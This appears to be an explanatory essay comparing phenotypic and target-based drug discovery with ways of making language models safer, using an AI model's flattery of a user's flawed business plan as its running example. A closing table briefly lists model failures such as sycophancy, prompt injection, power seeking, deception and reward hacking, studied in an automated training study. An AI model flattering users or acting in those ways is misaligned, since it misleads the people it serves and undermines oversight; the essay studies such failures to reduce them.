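# Phenotypic and target-based approaches to AI safety interventions

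## Two ways of finding a drug, and the AI interventions compared with them

Pharmacologists divide methods for discovering drugs into two main kinds. In a phenotypic approach, researchers expose diseased cells or animals to many compounds and keep the ones that improve the disease, whether or not anyone can explain why. (A phenotype is the set of measurable traits of a cell or organism.) In a target-based approach, researchers first choose a target, which is a molecule, usually a protein, that they think causes the disease, and then look for a compound that acts on it.

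People who try to make AI language models safer face a similar choice. They can change a model in many ways and keep whichever change improves its measured behaviour, or they can look inside the model for the part that produces the bad behaviour and act on that part. Both are interventions, meaning deliberate changes intended to make the model behave more safely. Drugs come first in this comparison because they have a century of case histories.

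### Phenotypic screens, and how ezetimibe came out of one

A phenotypic screen needs a disease model, a library and an assay. The disease model is a living system that shows the disease or a stand-in for it, such as a dish of patients' cells or a hamster on a cholesterol-rich diet. The library is a collection of compounds, which may number from a few hundred to several hundred thousand. The assay is a repeatable measurement of how the disease model is doing. *From Phenotypic Hit to Chemical Probe* (Pasquer, Tsakoumagkos and Hoogendoorn, 2020) gives examples ranging from the growth and survival of cells to the light of a fluorescent protein. The researchers apply each compound to the disease model and read the assay. A compound with a good enough reading is a hit, and chemists then make variants of it and test those with the assay too.

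Paul Ehrlich's laboratory worked this way in the early twentieth century. *Phenotypic Screening in C. elegans* (Bulterijs and Braeckman, 2020) recounts that Ehrlich and his colleagues synthesised 900 compounds and tested them systematically on rabbits with syphilis. Compound 606 worked, and it came into general use in 1910 under the name Salvarsan.

The quality of the disease model limits how useful a screen of this kind can be. Bulterijs and Braeckman describe a test of compounds against a defect that causes most cystic fibrosis, in which a channel protein does not reach its proper place in the cell. Most of the compounds worked in only one of the two cell lines tested. Nine worked in both, but only two of those corrected the defect in cells taken directly from human airways.

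Researchers search for the target after they find a hit, if they search at all. One method uses the compound as bait. Chemists attach a group that bonds to neighbouring proteins under ultraviolet light, then pull the compound out of the cell and identify the proteins attached to it. Pasquer and colleagues call the search challenging and laborious. In one case they describe, a team had a compound that made certain brain cells secrete more of a protein called apoE. The bait method pointed to a receptor, LXRβ, that the team believed it had already ruled out using a commercial kit, which turned out to be faulty. Regulators do not require a drug's target to be known before they approve it, and Bulterijs and Braeckman cite a study in which 7% of known drugs had no known molecular mechanism.

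Vincent, Nueda and colleagues (2022), in *Phenotypic Drug Discovery*, list ezetimibe, a pill that lowers cholesterol by blocking its absorption in the gut, among the approved drugs that trace back to a phenotypic assay. But the work that led to it began with a target, which turned out to be the wrong one. According to the review *Low-Density Lipoprotein Cholesterol-Lowering Drugs*, chemists were trying to inhibit an enzyme called ACAT and only later found that the drug reduced cholesterol absorption, through a mechanism that was then unknown.

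From there the chemists relied on results in hamsters, as they describe in *Discovery of … (SCH 58235)* (1998). An earlier compound, SCH 48461, already lowered cholesterol in people. The chemists worked out which substances the body probably turns it into, made those substances, gave them to cholesterol-fed hamsters for seven days and measured the cholesterol in their blood and livers. Using the pattern of results, they designed a molecule that kept the helpful chemical changes and blocked the sites where the body might damage it. This was SCH 58235, now called ezetimibe. A daily dose of 0.04 milligrams per kilogram produced half of the full effect on liver cholesterol.

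Tests in rhesus monkeys followed, and then a clinical study. *The Effect of Polyphenols on Hypercholesterolemia* notes that the clinical study began while the mechanism was still unknown. In people, two weeks of treatment cut the fraction of cholesterol absorbed by 54%. *Novel amino-β-lactam derivatives as potent cholesterol absorption inhibitors* dates the drug's approval to 2002 and the discovery of its target to 2004.

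Ezetimibe's target is NPC1L1, a protein on the surface of the cells that line the small intestine. *Niemann-Pick C1 Like 1 protein is critical for intestinal cholesterol absorption* (2004) reports that mice lacking the protein absorb much less cholesterol than normal mice, and that ezetimibe had no effect on them. This linked the drug to the pathway but left open whether it acts on NPC1L1 itself or on a neighbouring step. In *The target of ezetimibe is Niemann-Pick C1-Like 1 (NPC1L1)*, Garcia-Calvo, Lisnock and colleagues (2005) used an assay they had built to test whether labelled ezetimibe binds directly to the protein, and found that it does. The drug had already been approved by then, although its target had been "elusive", as Garcia-Calvo and colleagues remark.

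### Target-based programmes, and how imatinib came out of one

A target-based programme runs in nearly the opposite order. It starts with a hypothesis about what causes the disease, such as an overactive protein. The next step ought to be target validation, meaning tests that show the protein does cause the disease. Researchers then run a binding screen, in which they purify the protein and measure which compounds in a library stick to it or stop it working. If they know the protein's shape well enough, they can instead design a compound on a computer. Chemists improve the best candidates, and researchers only then test in cells, animals and finally patients whether acting on the target does any good.

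Screening compounds against a purified protein is fast. Bulterijs and Braeckman write that some companies have run more than 100,000 assays a day. The weak point is the hypothesis that acting on the target will treat the disease, because a compound can hit its target perfectly without helping the patient. The same review reports that GlaxoSmithKline researchers spent seven years screening compounds against 70 targets to find new antibacterial drugs. They got five leads and could take none of them further.

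Imatinib, a treatment for chronic myeloid leukaemia, is the standard example of success. Hochhaus, Talpaz and colleagues (2026), in *From fatal disease to functional cure*, trace its history to 1960, when Peter Nowell and David Hungerford noticed an abnormally short chromosome in cells from patients with this leukaemia. Janet Rowley showed in 1973 that chromosomes 9 and 22 had swapped pieces. Researchers found in the 1980s that the swap joins two genes into one, *BCR::ABL1*, which encodes a tyrosine kinase, an enzyme that passes on signals by attaching phosphate groups to other proteins. This one is permanently switched on, so the cell keeps receiving the signal to grow.

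Nearly every patient had the fused gene, *BCR::ABL1*, but many researchers thought it might only accompany the disease. That changed in 1990, when separate laboratories gave mice the gene as their only cancer-causing abnormality and the mice developed leukaemia. These experiments are among the clearest examples of target validation in biology.

The starting compound, however, came from a screen against a different enzyme, protein kinase C, and chemists at Ciba-Geigy (now part of Novartis) modified it. *Past, present, and future of Bcr-Abl inhibitors* describes the changes. An amide group made the compound active against tyrosine kinases, a substitution on one ring removed its activity against protein kinase C, and a methyl group made it more selective for the leukaemia enzyme. A further addition made it soluble in water, so that patients could take it by mouth.

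The oncologist Brian Druker then tested it on isolated enzymes and cells. It killed cells that carried *BCR::ABL1* and spared otherwise identical cells that did not. The first trial in patients began in June 1998. Of the 54 patients who received at least 300 milligrams, 53 had a complete haematologic response, meaning roughly that their blood counts returned to normal. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the drug in May 2001.

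Knowing the target remained useful after that. When some patients relapsed, researchers knew which gene to examine, and in many of these patients they found mutations there that stopped imatinib from binding well. Chemists later designed another drug, ponatinib, to work against one of those mutations. However, Vincent and colleagues point out that imatinib also inhibits other kinases, including c-KIT and PDGFR, and that this probably helps it against other cancers. "Target-based" therefore describes how people found a drug, and the drug may still act on other molecules.

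Both routes remain useful, and which has produced more new kinds of drug depends on the years counted. *The discovery of first-in-class drugs* (2014) attributes 78 of the 113 such drugs from 1999 to 2013 to the target-based route, while an earlier count that stopped at 2008 found more from phenotypic screening.

### Has anyone made this comparison for AI safety?

Apparently no one has compared AI safety interventions with these two approaches to drug discovery in print, though this is hard to confirm. The closest precedent is a blog post about drug research, *Is model interpretability a code smell?* It discusses large AI models trained on biological data, whose users often ask for tools that explain the predictions. The post compares this to wishing that a phenotypic screen also identified the responsible protein. It argues that laboratories use such screens without that information and adjust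 their procedures to what they do learn. It also warns that an explanation constructed after the fact may be just a plausible story, a concern that applies equally to language models.

*Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) draws a related distinction in AI research between prompting, which changes the text a model receives, and mechanistic interpretability, which studies a model's internal parts. It treats both as sciences in which researchers learn by intervening. Its framework comes from David Marr's levels of analysis, a scheme for describing an information-processing system at different degrees of abstraction. This distinction concerns where the researcher intervenes, while the drug distinction concerns how the researcher arrived at the intervention. Sorting AI safety techniques by the drug distinction is best read as a proposal with no established literature behind it.

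### What there is to change in a language model

Suppose someone asks a language model to assess a business plan that leaves out the rent, and the model calls the plan excellent. Researchers call this habit of flattering the user sycophancy, and it will be the example for all the terms that follow.

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text. It writes by picking a fragment, adding it to the text and repeating the computation. The computation passes through a stack of layers and involves two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, usually billions of them, and they then stay the same for every input. The model computes the activations at each layer as it processes a particular input. For each fragment of text, each layer produces a list of perhaps several thousand activations, written *h*.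 If the model detects that the user's business plan leaves out rent, or that the user sounds proud of the plan, that information has to be somewhere in the activations.

To measure the flattery, researchers build an evaluation, a set of test inputs with a scoring rule. It might contain 500 flawed plans, each presented once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's. The score is how often the model praises the user's plans minus how often it praises the stranger's. A model that doesn't flatter would score about zero, but so would one that praises everything, so researchers should also count how often the model mentions the flaw.

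In fine-tuning, developers collect examples of the replies they want, here candid ones, and train the model further on them. An optimisation procedure adjusts the model's weights in small steps to make such replies more probable. It may change a great many weights at once, and no engineer chooses which.

A steering vector changes the activations while the model runs, without changing the weights. It is a fixed list of numbers, *v*, as long as *h*. A common way to make one is to record the activations for a batch of flattering replies and a batch of candid ones, average each batch, and subtract the candid average from the flattering one. The developers then replace *h* with *h* + *αv* at some layer, where *α* sets the strength. A negative *α* should push the model away from flattery, but the developers have to test how strong it can be before the replies turn rude or incoherent.

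The other terms belong to mechanistic interpretability, which *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) describes as a bottom-up approach that examines layers, neurons and the connections between them. A list of activations is also a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a feature is a direction in that space that appears to stand for a concept a person can name. To name a feature, a researcher reads the texts for which *h* points strongly in that direction. If most of them contain effusive praise, the researcher labels the feature "praise", though the label may be wrong.

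Sparse autoencoders are a way to find features in bulk. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites *h* as a sum:

*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each *d* is a direction, each *f* measures how strongly that direction is present, and *b* is a constant. The number of directions, *n*, is usually much larger than the length of *h*. Training rewards the network for reproducing *h* accurately and penalises it for using many non-zero *f*s at once, so any given text activates only a few of the many features in the dictionary. For the reply about the business plan, these might include one feature for praise and another for money.

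A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. In a hypothetical example, one component might detect signs that the user wrote the plan, and a second might pass this information to the position where the reply begins, making words of praise more probable there. To test whether the components do this, researchers use ablation, which removes a component from the computation by setting its output to zero or to an average value. They can also ablate a direction. If *u* is the direction, scaled to length one, they replace *h* with *h* − (*h*·*u*)*u*, which removes the part of *h* that points along *u* and keeps the rest.

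Ablation is the counterpart of studying mice without NPC1L1, since both test whether an effect disappears when a component is removed. In the leukaemia experiments of 1990, researchers did the reverse, introducing the suspected cause and waiting to see whether the disease developed. Researchers can do the same with a language model by adding the "praise" direction to the activations for a neutral reply and checking whether flattery appears.

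### The two plainest cases

A team that wants a model to flatter users less, but has no theory of what causes the flattery, can take a phenotypic approach. It could fine-tune thirty versions of the model, using different example replies and training settings, and run the flattery evaluation on each. It would then keep the version with the lowest score, after checking for side effects such as new rudeness or worse arithmetic. The thirty versions are the library, the evaluation is the assay, and the version the team keeps is the hit. If someone later finds out what the training changed inside that version, the discovery will be like that of NPC1L1, which was identified as ezetimibe's target after the drug had been found.

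A second team starts by studying the model's internals. It traces the circuit that connects "the user wrote this" to praise, and confirms by experiment that flattery fades without the circuit and that artificially activating the circuit causes flattery. Then it ablates the circuit permanently. This is a target-based approach, with the circuit as the target. The second team still runs the evaluation, just as imatinib still had to be tested in patients, but it chose what to change based on a claim about the cause. If the score doesn't fall, the first team trains a thirty-first version, while the second has to work out whether it misread the circuit or the model has another way of producing the same praise.

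## What decides whether an approach is phenotypic or target-based

The two teams working on flattery are easy to sort because they differ in what they change, how they choose the change, and whether they start from a theory of the cause. Most real projects are harder to sort. A team may have a theory and ignore it, or change activations without knowing what they represent, so a sorting rule has to specify which of these differences counts.

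### Where the intervention acts

An obvious rule would be to classify interventions by the part of the system they change. Rewriting the prompt or training on better replies would be phenotypic, and changing activations would be target-based, because activations are inside the model.

This rule can't be right, because it would put every drug in one class. A drug must act on some molecule to have any effect. Ezetimibe, for example, was discovered through tests on hamsters, yet it binds to a particular protein, just as imatinib does.

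Where an intervention acts doesn't decide whether an approach is phenotypic or target-based for language models either. Anything that changes a model's reply also changes its activations, even an extra sentence in the prompt. And an intervention on the prompt can come from target-based work. Suppose a team traces the circuit behind a model's flattery and finds that it responds to phrases like "my plan". The team could write a filter that changes "my plan" to "a plan" before the model reads it. The filter changes only the input, but the team chose it because of a claim about the model's internals. A phenotypic approach can also act on the internals, as when someone tries thousands of steering vectors and keeps the one with the best score without asking what it does inside the model.

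### What the researchers measured, and what they named first

It is better to classify an approach by its selection signal, the measurement researchers use to choose between candidates. *Brief Overview of Approaches and Challenges in New Antibiotic Development* makes roughly this distinction, separating approaches that measure a compound's effect on its target from those that measure its effect on cells, tissue or a whole organism.

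This works for most drugs, but a test on cells can be part of either approach. According to the same review, target-based screens sometimes use cells that make large amounts of the target instead of the purified protein. The cancer drug gefitinib is hard to classify because its target was EGFR, a receptor that passes growth signals into the cell, but researchers found the compound through a screen on a line of cancer cells. Swinney and Anthony (2011), in *How were new medicines discovered?*, class gefitinib as target-based. They class aripiprazole (an antipsychotic), varenicline (for giving up smoking) and fulvestrant (for breast cancer) as phenotypic, although their researchers also had an established target and were looking for a new way to act on it.

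Some definitions of a phenotypic assay are broader still. *The value of translational biomarkers to phenotypic assays* defines the term to include any preclinical test in a physiological system, and lists biochemical pathways alongside animals and cells. Under that definition, a team that measured a single pathway in a dish could call its work phenotypic.

*Current Screening Methodologies in Drug Discovery for Selected Human Diseases* uses another rule, which is whether researchers look first for a useful effect or for a protein involved in the disease. This order isn't enough to classify an approach, because researchers can name a cause first and then not rely on it. The ezetimibe chemists had named the enzyme ACAT, but they continued their hamster experiments when it turned out to be wrong. A team could likewise name a circuit at the start of a research proposal and then choose among its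 steering vectors purely by evaluation score, which would hardly be target-based.

As a working criterion, then, an approach is target-based if researchers name an internal cause before they search for interventions and then choose among the candidates by their effect on that cause.

### The criterion in symbols

Let *M* be the original model, *I* the set of candidate interventions, and *M*ᵢ the model after intervention *i*. Let *S* be a behaviour score, where higher is better. A phenotypic approach has a single rule:

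choose *i* from *I* to maximise *S*(*M*ᵢ)

A target-based approach has three steps, in this order:

1. assert that component *c* causes behaviour *B*
2. choose *i* from *I* to maximise *T*(*i*, *c*)
3. check that *S*(*M*ᵢ) is higher than *S*(*M*)

*T*(*i*, *c*) measures how well intervention *i* changes component *c* as intended. If *c* is a circuit that produces praise, *T* might be the percentage by which the intervention lowers the circuit's output. In both approaches, the team would also reject candidate interventions with bad side effects.

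The two rules can select different candidates. Suppose *S* is the percentage of flawed business plans for which the model points out the missing rent, and the original model scores 40. One candidate lowers the output of *c* by 95% and raises the score to 55. Another lowers the output by only 30% but raises the score to 70. A phenotypic team would keep the candidate that scores 70. A target-based team would keep the one that lowers *c* the most, run the evaluation, and see that 55 is better than 40. Because it evaluates only the candidate it chose, it might never learn that the other scores 70, and so miss a hint that something besides *c* matters.

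Someone might choose the target-based approach despite its lower score if they believe that *c* is the main cause of flattery. If that's right, silencing *c* should also help in conversations that the evaluation doesn't cover, whereas the score of 70 may depend on some peculiarity of the test plans.

According to Swinney and Anthony, a target-based drug project succeeds only if at least three hypotheses are true. The first is that success in laboratory tests carries over to patients, which phenotypic researchers also have to assume. The second is that the target matters in the human disease, and the third is that the drug's particular way of acting on the target produces the desired response. They think the third is underrated. One of their examples is raltegravir, which blocks integrase, an enzyme HIV needs. Researchers discovered it only after using different kinds of test to investigate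 several ways of interfering with the enzyme. The corresponding difficulty for a language model is choosing *T*. A team could set a circuit's output to zero, set it to an average value or weaken it, and these may have quite different effects on the model's replies.

The boundary between the two approaches is not sharp. If a candidate fails the check in step 3, the team will probably try another, and if it does this fifty times, the final choice depends heavily on the behaviour score. There is also an intermediate class, the mechanism-informed approach, in which the team uses partial knowledge of internals to decide what goes into *I* but uses *S* to pick the winner. Aripiprazole, varenicline and fulvestrant seem to fit best there. Swinney (2025), in the recorded lecture *How medicines were discovered*, says that drug discovery draws on serendipity, knowledge and empiricism, which leaves room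 for mixed approaches.

### Two counts of the same drugs

Definitions like these can decide an argument. They account for much of the disagreement between the two counts of first-in-class drugs mentioned earlier. (First-in-class means roughly that a drug is the first to work in a new way.)

Swinney and Anthony found 75 first-in-class drugs among those the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 1999 to 2008. Fifty were small molecules, the kind of compound usually made into pills. They credited 28 of the 50 to phenotypic screening, 17 to target-based work and 5 to the adaptation of natural substances. They counted the other 25 drugs separately. These were biologics, which are mostly large proteins such as antibodies.

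Eder, Sedrani and Wiesmann of Novartis extended the period to 2013 in *The discovery of first-in-class drugs*. They credited 78 of 113 drugs to target-based work and only 8 to phenotypic screening. They put another 25 in a separate class they named "chemocentric", and 2 fitted none of the three classes.

| What the count includes | Without a target | Target-based |
|---|---|---|
| Swinney and Anthony, small molecules, 1999–2008 | 28 | 17 |
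| The same, plus 25 biologics as target-based | 28 | 42 |
| Eder and colleagues, small molecules, 1999–2013 | 32 | 45 |
| Eder and colleagues, all drugs, 1999–2013 | 33 | 78 |
| The same, without the chemocentric drugs | 8 | 78 |

Including biologics is enough to reverse the result. To make an antibody, researchers usually have to know which protein it should attach to, so Eder and colleagues class biologics as target-based. Swinney and Anthony accept that the biologics in their study "can be considered" target-based too. Adding them changes the count from 28 phenotypic and 17 target-based drugs to 28 and 42, without any new information about the drugs.

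The longer period also matters, because 46 of the 113 drugs were approved from 2009 to 2013, and Eder and colleagues report that most of the additional drugs came from target-based work. They think the earlier count came too soon, because the median drug in their data took 22 years from the first publication of the idea to approval, and the main tools for target-based work became available only between about 1985 and 2000. Swinney and Anthony had considered such a delay and saw little sign of it in their ten years of data. Five more years of approvals make the delay more believable, though Eder and colleagues found no statistically significant trend in favour of either approach over their fifteen years.

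The fall from 28 to 8 on the phenotypic side comes entirely from the definition. Eder and colleagues found 33 drugs that came from work without a target hypothesis, which is more than 28. But they reserve the term "phenotypic screening" for tests of large numbers of compounds, usually chosen at random, in an assay that assumes no target. They call a drug chemocentric if the researchers started from a compound with known effects. Varenicline is chemocentric because its chemists started from cytisine, a plant substance known since 1912 to act like nicotine. So is ingenol angelate, a skin treatment from a family of plants that people have used on warts since at least 400 BC.

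A drug-by-drug comparison of the two lists shows little agreement between their labels. For 1999 to 2008, Eder and colleagues list 67 of Swinney and Anthony's 75 drugs. Swinney and Anthony credited 28 drugs to phenotypic screening, and 23 of these are on both lists. Eder and colleagues call only two of the 23 phenotypic: sirolimus, which suppresses the immune system, and the antibiotic daptomycin. They also label alemtuzumab phenotypic, which Swinney and Anthony had filed under biologics. Researchers produced this antibody by immunising against human blood cells, without knowing what it would bind to.

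Under the working criterion, chemocentric discovery without a target is still phenotypic. The chemists start with a library of relatives of a known compound, but they choose among them by their effects. Eder and colleagues report that 18 of their 45 target-based small molecules also began with known compounds, such as substances known to bind the target. Where candidates come from is therefore separate from how chemists rank them, and the chemocentric class mixes the two.

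The result also depends on which drugs are counted. Besides first-in-class drugs, Swinney and Anthony counted 164 "followers", which work in much the same way as an existing drug. Of these, 83 came from target-based work and 30 from phenotypic work. This is unsurprising, since an earlier drug has usually already shown that acting on the target helps patients. Sadri (2023), in *Is Target-Based Drug Discovery Efficient?*, searched 150 years of literature for the origins of all approved drugs and traced only 9.4% of the small-molecule drugs to target-based assays. The figure is low partly because many of those drugs are older than the assays.

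Anyone who compares the success of phenotypic and target-based interventions on language models will run into the same problem, possibly with fine-tuning in place of biologics. If one author counts every variant of fine-tuning as phenotypic and another leaves it out, they may reach opposite conclusions from the same experiments.

### Two laboratories and one steering vector

Suppose two laboratories independently try to reduce flattery in the same model. The first generates 1,000 steering vectors, runs the flattery evaluation with each, and keeps the one that scores best. The second looks for the cause and finds a direction in the activations that tracks whether the user wrote the plan. Flattery fades when the laboratory ablates this direction and appears when it adds the direction to a neutral conversation, so it builds a vector that pushes in the opposite direction. Suppose also that the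 two vectors are identical, though this would never happen in practice.

Applied to the original model at the same layer and strength, the two vectors produce identical models, so no test of the resulting model could reveal which laboratory made the vector. If the terms described interventions themselves, the same vector would be both phenotypic and target-based.

The laboratories differ in what they know. The one that searched has a score, which is probably too high because it belongs to the best of 1,000 candidates. Even if none of the vectors had any effect and the model always mentioned the missing rent half the time, chance would move each score on 500 independent test plans by about 2.2 percentage points (one standard deviation). The highest of 1,000 such scores should then be about 7 points above the true rate. To correct for this, the laboratory has to test its winning vector on new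 plans.

The laboratory that looked for the cause evaluated a single vector, so its score isn't inflated in this way unless it tried many directions first. Its ablation results also give it some reason to expect less flattery when users submit poems or legal briefs, provided that the same direction represents authorship there. If the flattery returns after a model update, the laboratory knows where to look first, much as researchers knew which gene to examine when leukaemia patients relapsed on imatinib.

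The laboratory that searched could run the same ablations a month later to get this evidence too, just as researchers identified ezetimibe's target two years after the drug's approval. An approach's class still matters even though either laboratory can collect the other's evidence afterwards, because companies decide whether to release a model based on the evidence they have at the time. An explanation that comes later also needs its own tests.

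### Drugs that work through another target

The opposite puzzle arises when researchers choose a target, develop a drug that works, and then discover that it works through a different mechanism. Gabapentin, a treatment for epilepsy and nerve pain, is a well-documented case.

According to Alles, Cain and Snutch (2020), in *Pregabalin as a Pain Therapeutic*, chemists designed gabapentin to mimic GABA, a substance that quiets nerve cells. The drug suppressed seizures, but apparently not by mimicking GABA. *Antiepileptic Drug Discovery and Development* reports that it has shown no activity at two types of GABA receptor or at a protein that transports GABA. To find out what it does bind to, researchers attached a radioactive label to it and purified the brain protein it stuck to, which was the α2δ subunit of certain calcium channels. By binding there, gabapentin reduces the flow of calcium into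 nerve cells and so weakens their signals. *Voltage‐gated calcium channels and their auxiliary subunits* calls the discovery of this target completely fortuitous, since no one would otherwise have had a reason to consider the subunit.

Gabapentin is hard to classify because researchers arrived at it through a hypothesis about GABA, but kept developing it for its effect on seizures after that hypothesis had failed. "Mechanism-informed" is probably the best description, though the mechanism was wrong.

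Researchers had reported that the experimental cancer drug OTS964 targets a protein called PBK. *What Are the Reasons for Continuing Failures in Cancer Therapy?* describes a study in which Lin and colleagues used CRISPR, a method of editing genes, to test the supposed targets of ten cancer drugs, including OTS964. The drugs were aimed at six proteins in total. The reasoning is the same as for the mice without NPC1L1. If cells that lack a protein still respond to a drug, the drug must be working through something else. *Breakthroughs in Medicinal Chemistry* reports that cancer cells could grow without some of the supposed targets, and that some of the drugs worked through other molecules. OTS964 acts on CDK11 rather than PBK. The original claims were based on older techniques that are less precise than CRISPR, such as RNA interference, so the results partly reflect the quality of target validation.

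OTS964 is still being studied after the correction, now as a CDK11 inhibitor. *Targeting CDK11 in Rhabdoid Tumor of the Kidney* reports that it slowed the growth of kidney tumour cells and prolonged the lives of mice with tumours. The molecule is the same, but researchers no longer have any reason to look for patients whose tumours depend on PBK.

These are not isolated cases. *A Decade in a Systematic Review* (Seal, Trapotsi et al., 2024) notes that several drugs do not work through the target researchers had claimed for them.

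The same thing could easily happen with a language model. Suppose a team ablates a circuit it believes causes flattery, and the flattery score improves. Later someone notices that the circuit controls the length of replies. The model now writes two sentences instead of ten, which leaves less room for praise. The team's approach was still target-based, because it named a cause and chose its intervention for the effect on that cause. But the team has lost its reason to expect candour outside the evaluation. It has one intervention with a good score on 500 business plans, which is about as much as a phenotypic team would have after trying a single candidate.

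Both puzzles go away if the labels describe how people found an intervention, as with imatinib, and what evidence they gathered along the way. That evidence may turn out to be weaker than they thought.

### Four questions to put to a technique

Four questions usually give enough information to place a technique.

1. *Where do the candidates come from?* They may be random, like most of the compounds in a large library, or variants of something that already works, like the relatives of cytisine. They may also come from a hypothesis about internals, as gabapentin did. The answer doesn't settle the class by itself, but it shows how much the researchers assumed before they measured anything.

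2. *What ranks the candidates?* If it is a behaviour score, the approach is phenotypic or mechanism-informed. If it is the effect on a component, the approach is probably target-based. Many projects have several stages with a different measurement at each, and then it helps to ask which stage eliminated most of the candidates.

3. *Did anyone name an internal cause before the search?* Published papers can be misleading here, because authors write the introduction after they know the results. An explanation that appears on the first page may have been the last thing the team thought of. Dated plans or earlier drafts are better evidence.

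4. *Would the team have dropped the work if the named cause had proved false?* For imatinib the answer is probably yes. If the mouse experiments of 1990 had shown *BCR::ABL1* to be harmless, there would have been little reason to try a drug against its enzyme in leukaemia patients. For ezetimibe the answer is no, since the ACAT idea did fail and the chemists carried on.

The question about dropping the work is the hardest to answer, because researchers have a reason to name a cause even when they don't depend on it. *measuring drug target success*, a LessWrong post, notes that drugs often turn out to work by a different mechanism from the supposed one, but that anyone who tries to advance a drug without proposing a mechanism will lose all credibility. AI researchers may feel a similar pressure to cite a circuit or feature to explain a technique that they chose for its scores. One useful sign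 is whether the team ran an experiment that could have ruled out its proposed cause, and whether it did so before it had a good behaviour score to protect.

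## Fine-tuning chosen by evaluation results

Those four questions are easy to answer for most safety fine-tuning, because the developers do not name an internal cause. They change the weights, score the replies and keep the version that scores best. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which turns people's preferences between replies into a score and trains the model to increase that score.

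### Training on human preferences

RLHF begins with people comparing replies to the same prompt. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application to language models, people chose among four replies at a time. Developers now often use pairs, according to *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023). For the business plan that leaves out the rent, one reply in a pair might mention the rent and the other might call the plan excellent.

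The developers then train a reward model, a second language model altered to output a single number, *r*(*x*, *y*), for a prompt *x* and a reply *y*. If people preferred *y*₁ to *y*₂, training lowers this loss:

−log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*))

The loss is small when the preferred reply has a much higher reward. A reward 2 points higher corresponds to a predicted 88% chance that a person would prefer that reply.

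Finally, the developers train the language model itself. Let ρ be the original model and π the model in training, each of which assigns a probability to every possible reply. The objective is to maximise

E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − *β* KL(π, ρ)

E is the average over prompts and over the replies that π generates to them. KL(π, ρ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log π(*y*|*x*) − log ρ(*y*|*x*) over the same replies. It is zero when the two models agree exactly, and it grows as π gives more probability to replies that ρ would rarely generate. The constant *β* sets how heavily this divergence counts against the reward. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ρ stays fixed during training and is usually a model that already follows instructions.

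The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgement. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) warns that without it, training can exploit flaws in the reward model and end in nonsensical text with a high reward. The penalty keeps replies close to those the reward model was trained on. It helps much less if the people making the comparisons liked flattery, because an accurate reward model then scores flattery highly too.

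*RLHF Deciphered* also notes a similarity to Bayesian inference. In theory, the best possible π is

π(*y*|*x*) ∝ ρ(*y*|*x*) · *e*^(*r*(*x*, *y*)/*β*)

The original model supplies the starting probabilities, and the rewards adjust them. With *β* = 0.1, if the candid reply's reward is 0.2 points higher than the flattering reply's, the odds of the candid reply relative to the flattering one rise by a factor of *e*², or about 7.4.

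The objective doesn't refer to any component of the model. The reward depends on the text, and the penalty depends on the probabilities the two models assign to it. The objective would therefore have the same value for any two networks that gave every reply the same probability, even if their circuits were entirely different. Training changes the model's internals, but nobody has to identify which weights cause flattery.

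RLHF is therefore phenotypic, with the reward model as the assay. Its optimiser improves one model in many small steps, whereas a drug screen tests a library of separate compounds.

### Adversarial training and the choice of a checkpoint

In adversarial training, developers look for inputs that make the model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. In symbols, they choose the weights *θ* to minimise

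E[max over *a* in *A* of *L*(*θ*, *a*(*x*))]

Here *A* is a set of attacks, such as role-play framings, *a*(*x*) is the request *x* with attack *a* added, and *L* is a loss that is high when the reply is bad. In practice, the developers find attacks that work on the current model, train against them, and search again.

Adversarial training is phenotypic because the only causes it identifies, the inputs that trigger the bad behaviour, lie outside the model. Similarly, a doctor who knows which foods trigger a patient's migraines hasn't found a drug target.

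An even simpler method is to save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training, then evaluate each one and keep the best. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports that the model began to overfit after one pass through the example replies, meaning that it got worse at predicting example replies it hadn't seen. Further training still improved both its reward-model score and people's ratings of its replies, so stopping at the first sign of overfitting would have produced a worse assistant.

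### An automated screen for ten kinds of failure

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and UC Berkeley, is the nearest thing to a high-throughput drug screen. In it, AI agents proposed 1,601 training methods for ten kinds of failure. An earlier system, described in *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), automated safety fine-tuning and evaluated the results by how often the model failed.

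| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that an adversarial prompt disguises |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | Contradicts its own neutral answers when a prompt applies pressure |
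| Hallucination | Makes claims that a supplied source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, the researchers picked an open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters that still had plenty of room to improve. Four agents surveyed the published methods. Five more, each running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and a shared leaderboard and wrote a short paper describing a method and the reasons for it. After a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored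 the model, and the result went on the leaderboard. The rules barred the agents from training on benchmark data or on replies written by a stronger model.

Three to five benchmarks, which are standard evaluations, measured each failure. The score on a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline)/(1 − baseline)

The leaderboard ranked methods by the geometric mean of these shares, which gives lower scores to methods with uneven results. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. A method scores zero if it does no better than the baseline on even one benchmark.

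On sycophancy, 98% of the candidate methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which is a published technique, so the candidates were far from a random library. Eder and colleagues would probably call this approach chemocentric, since the agents started from something known to work and tried variations.

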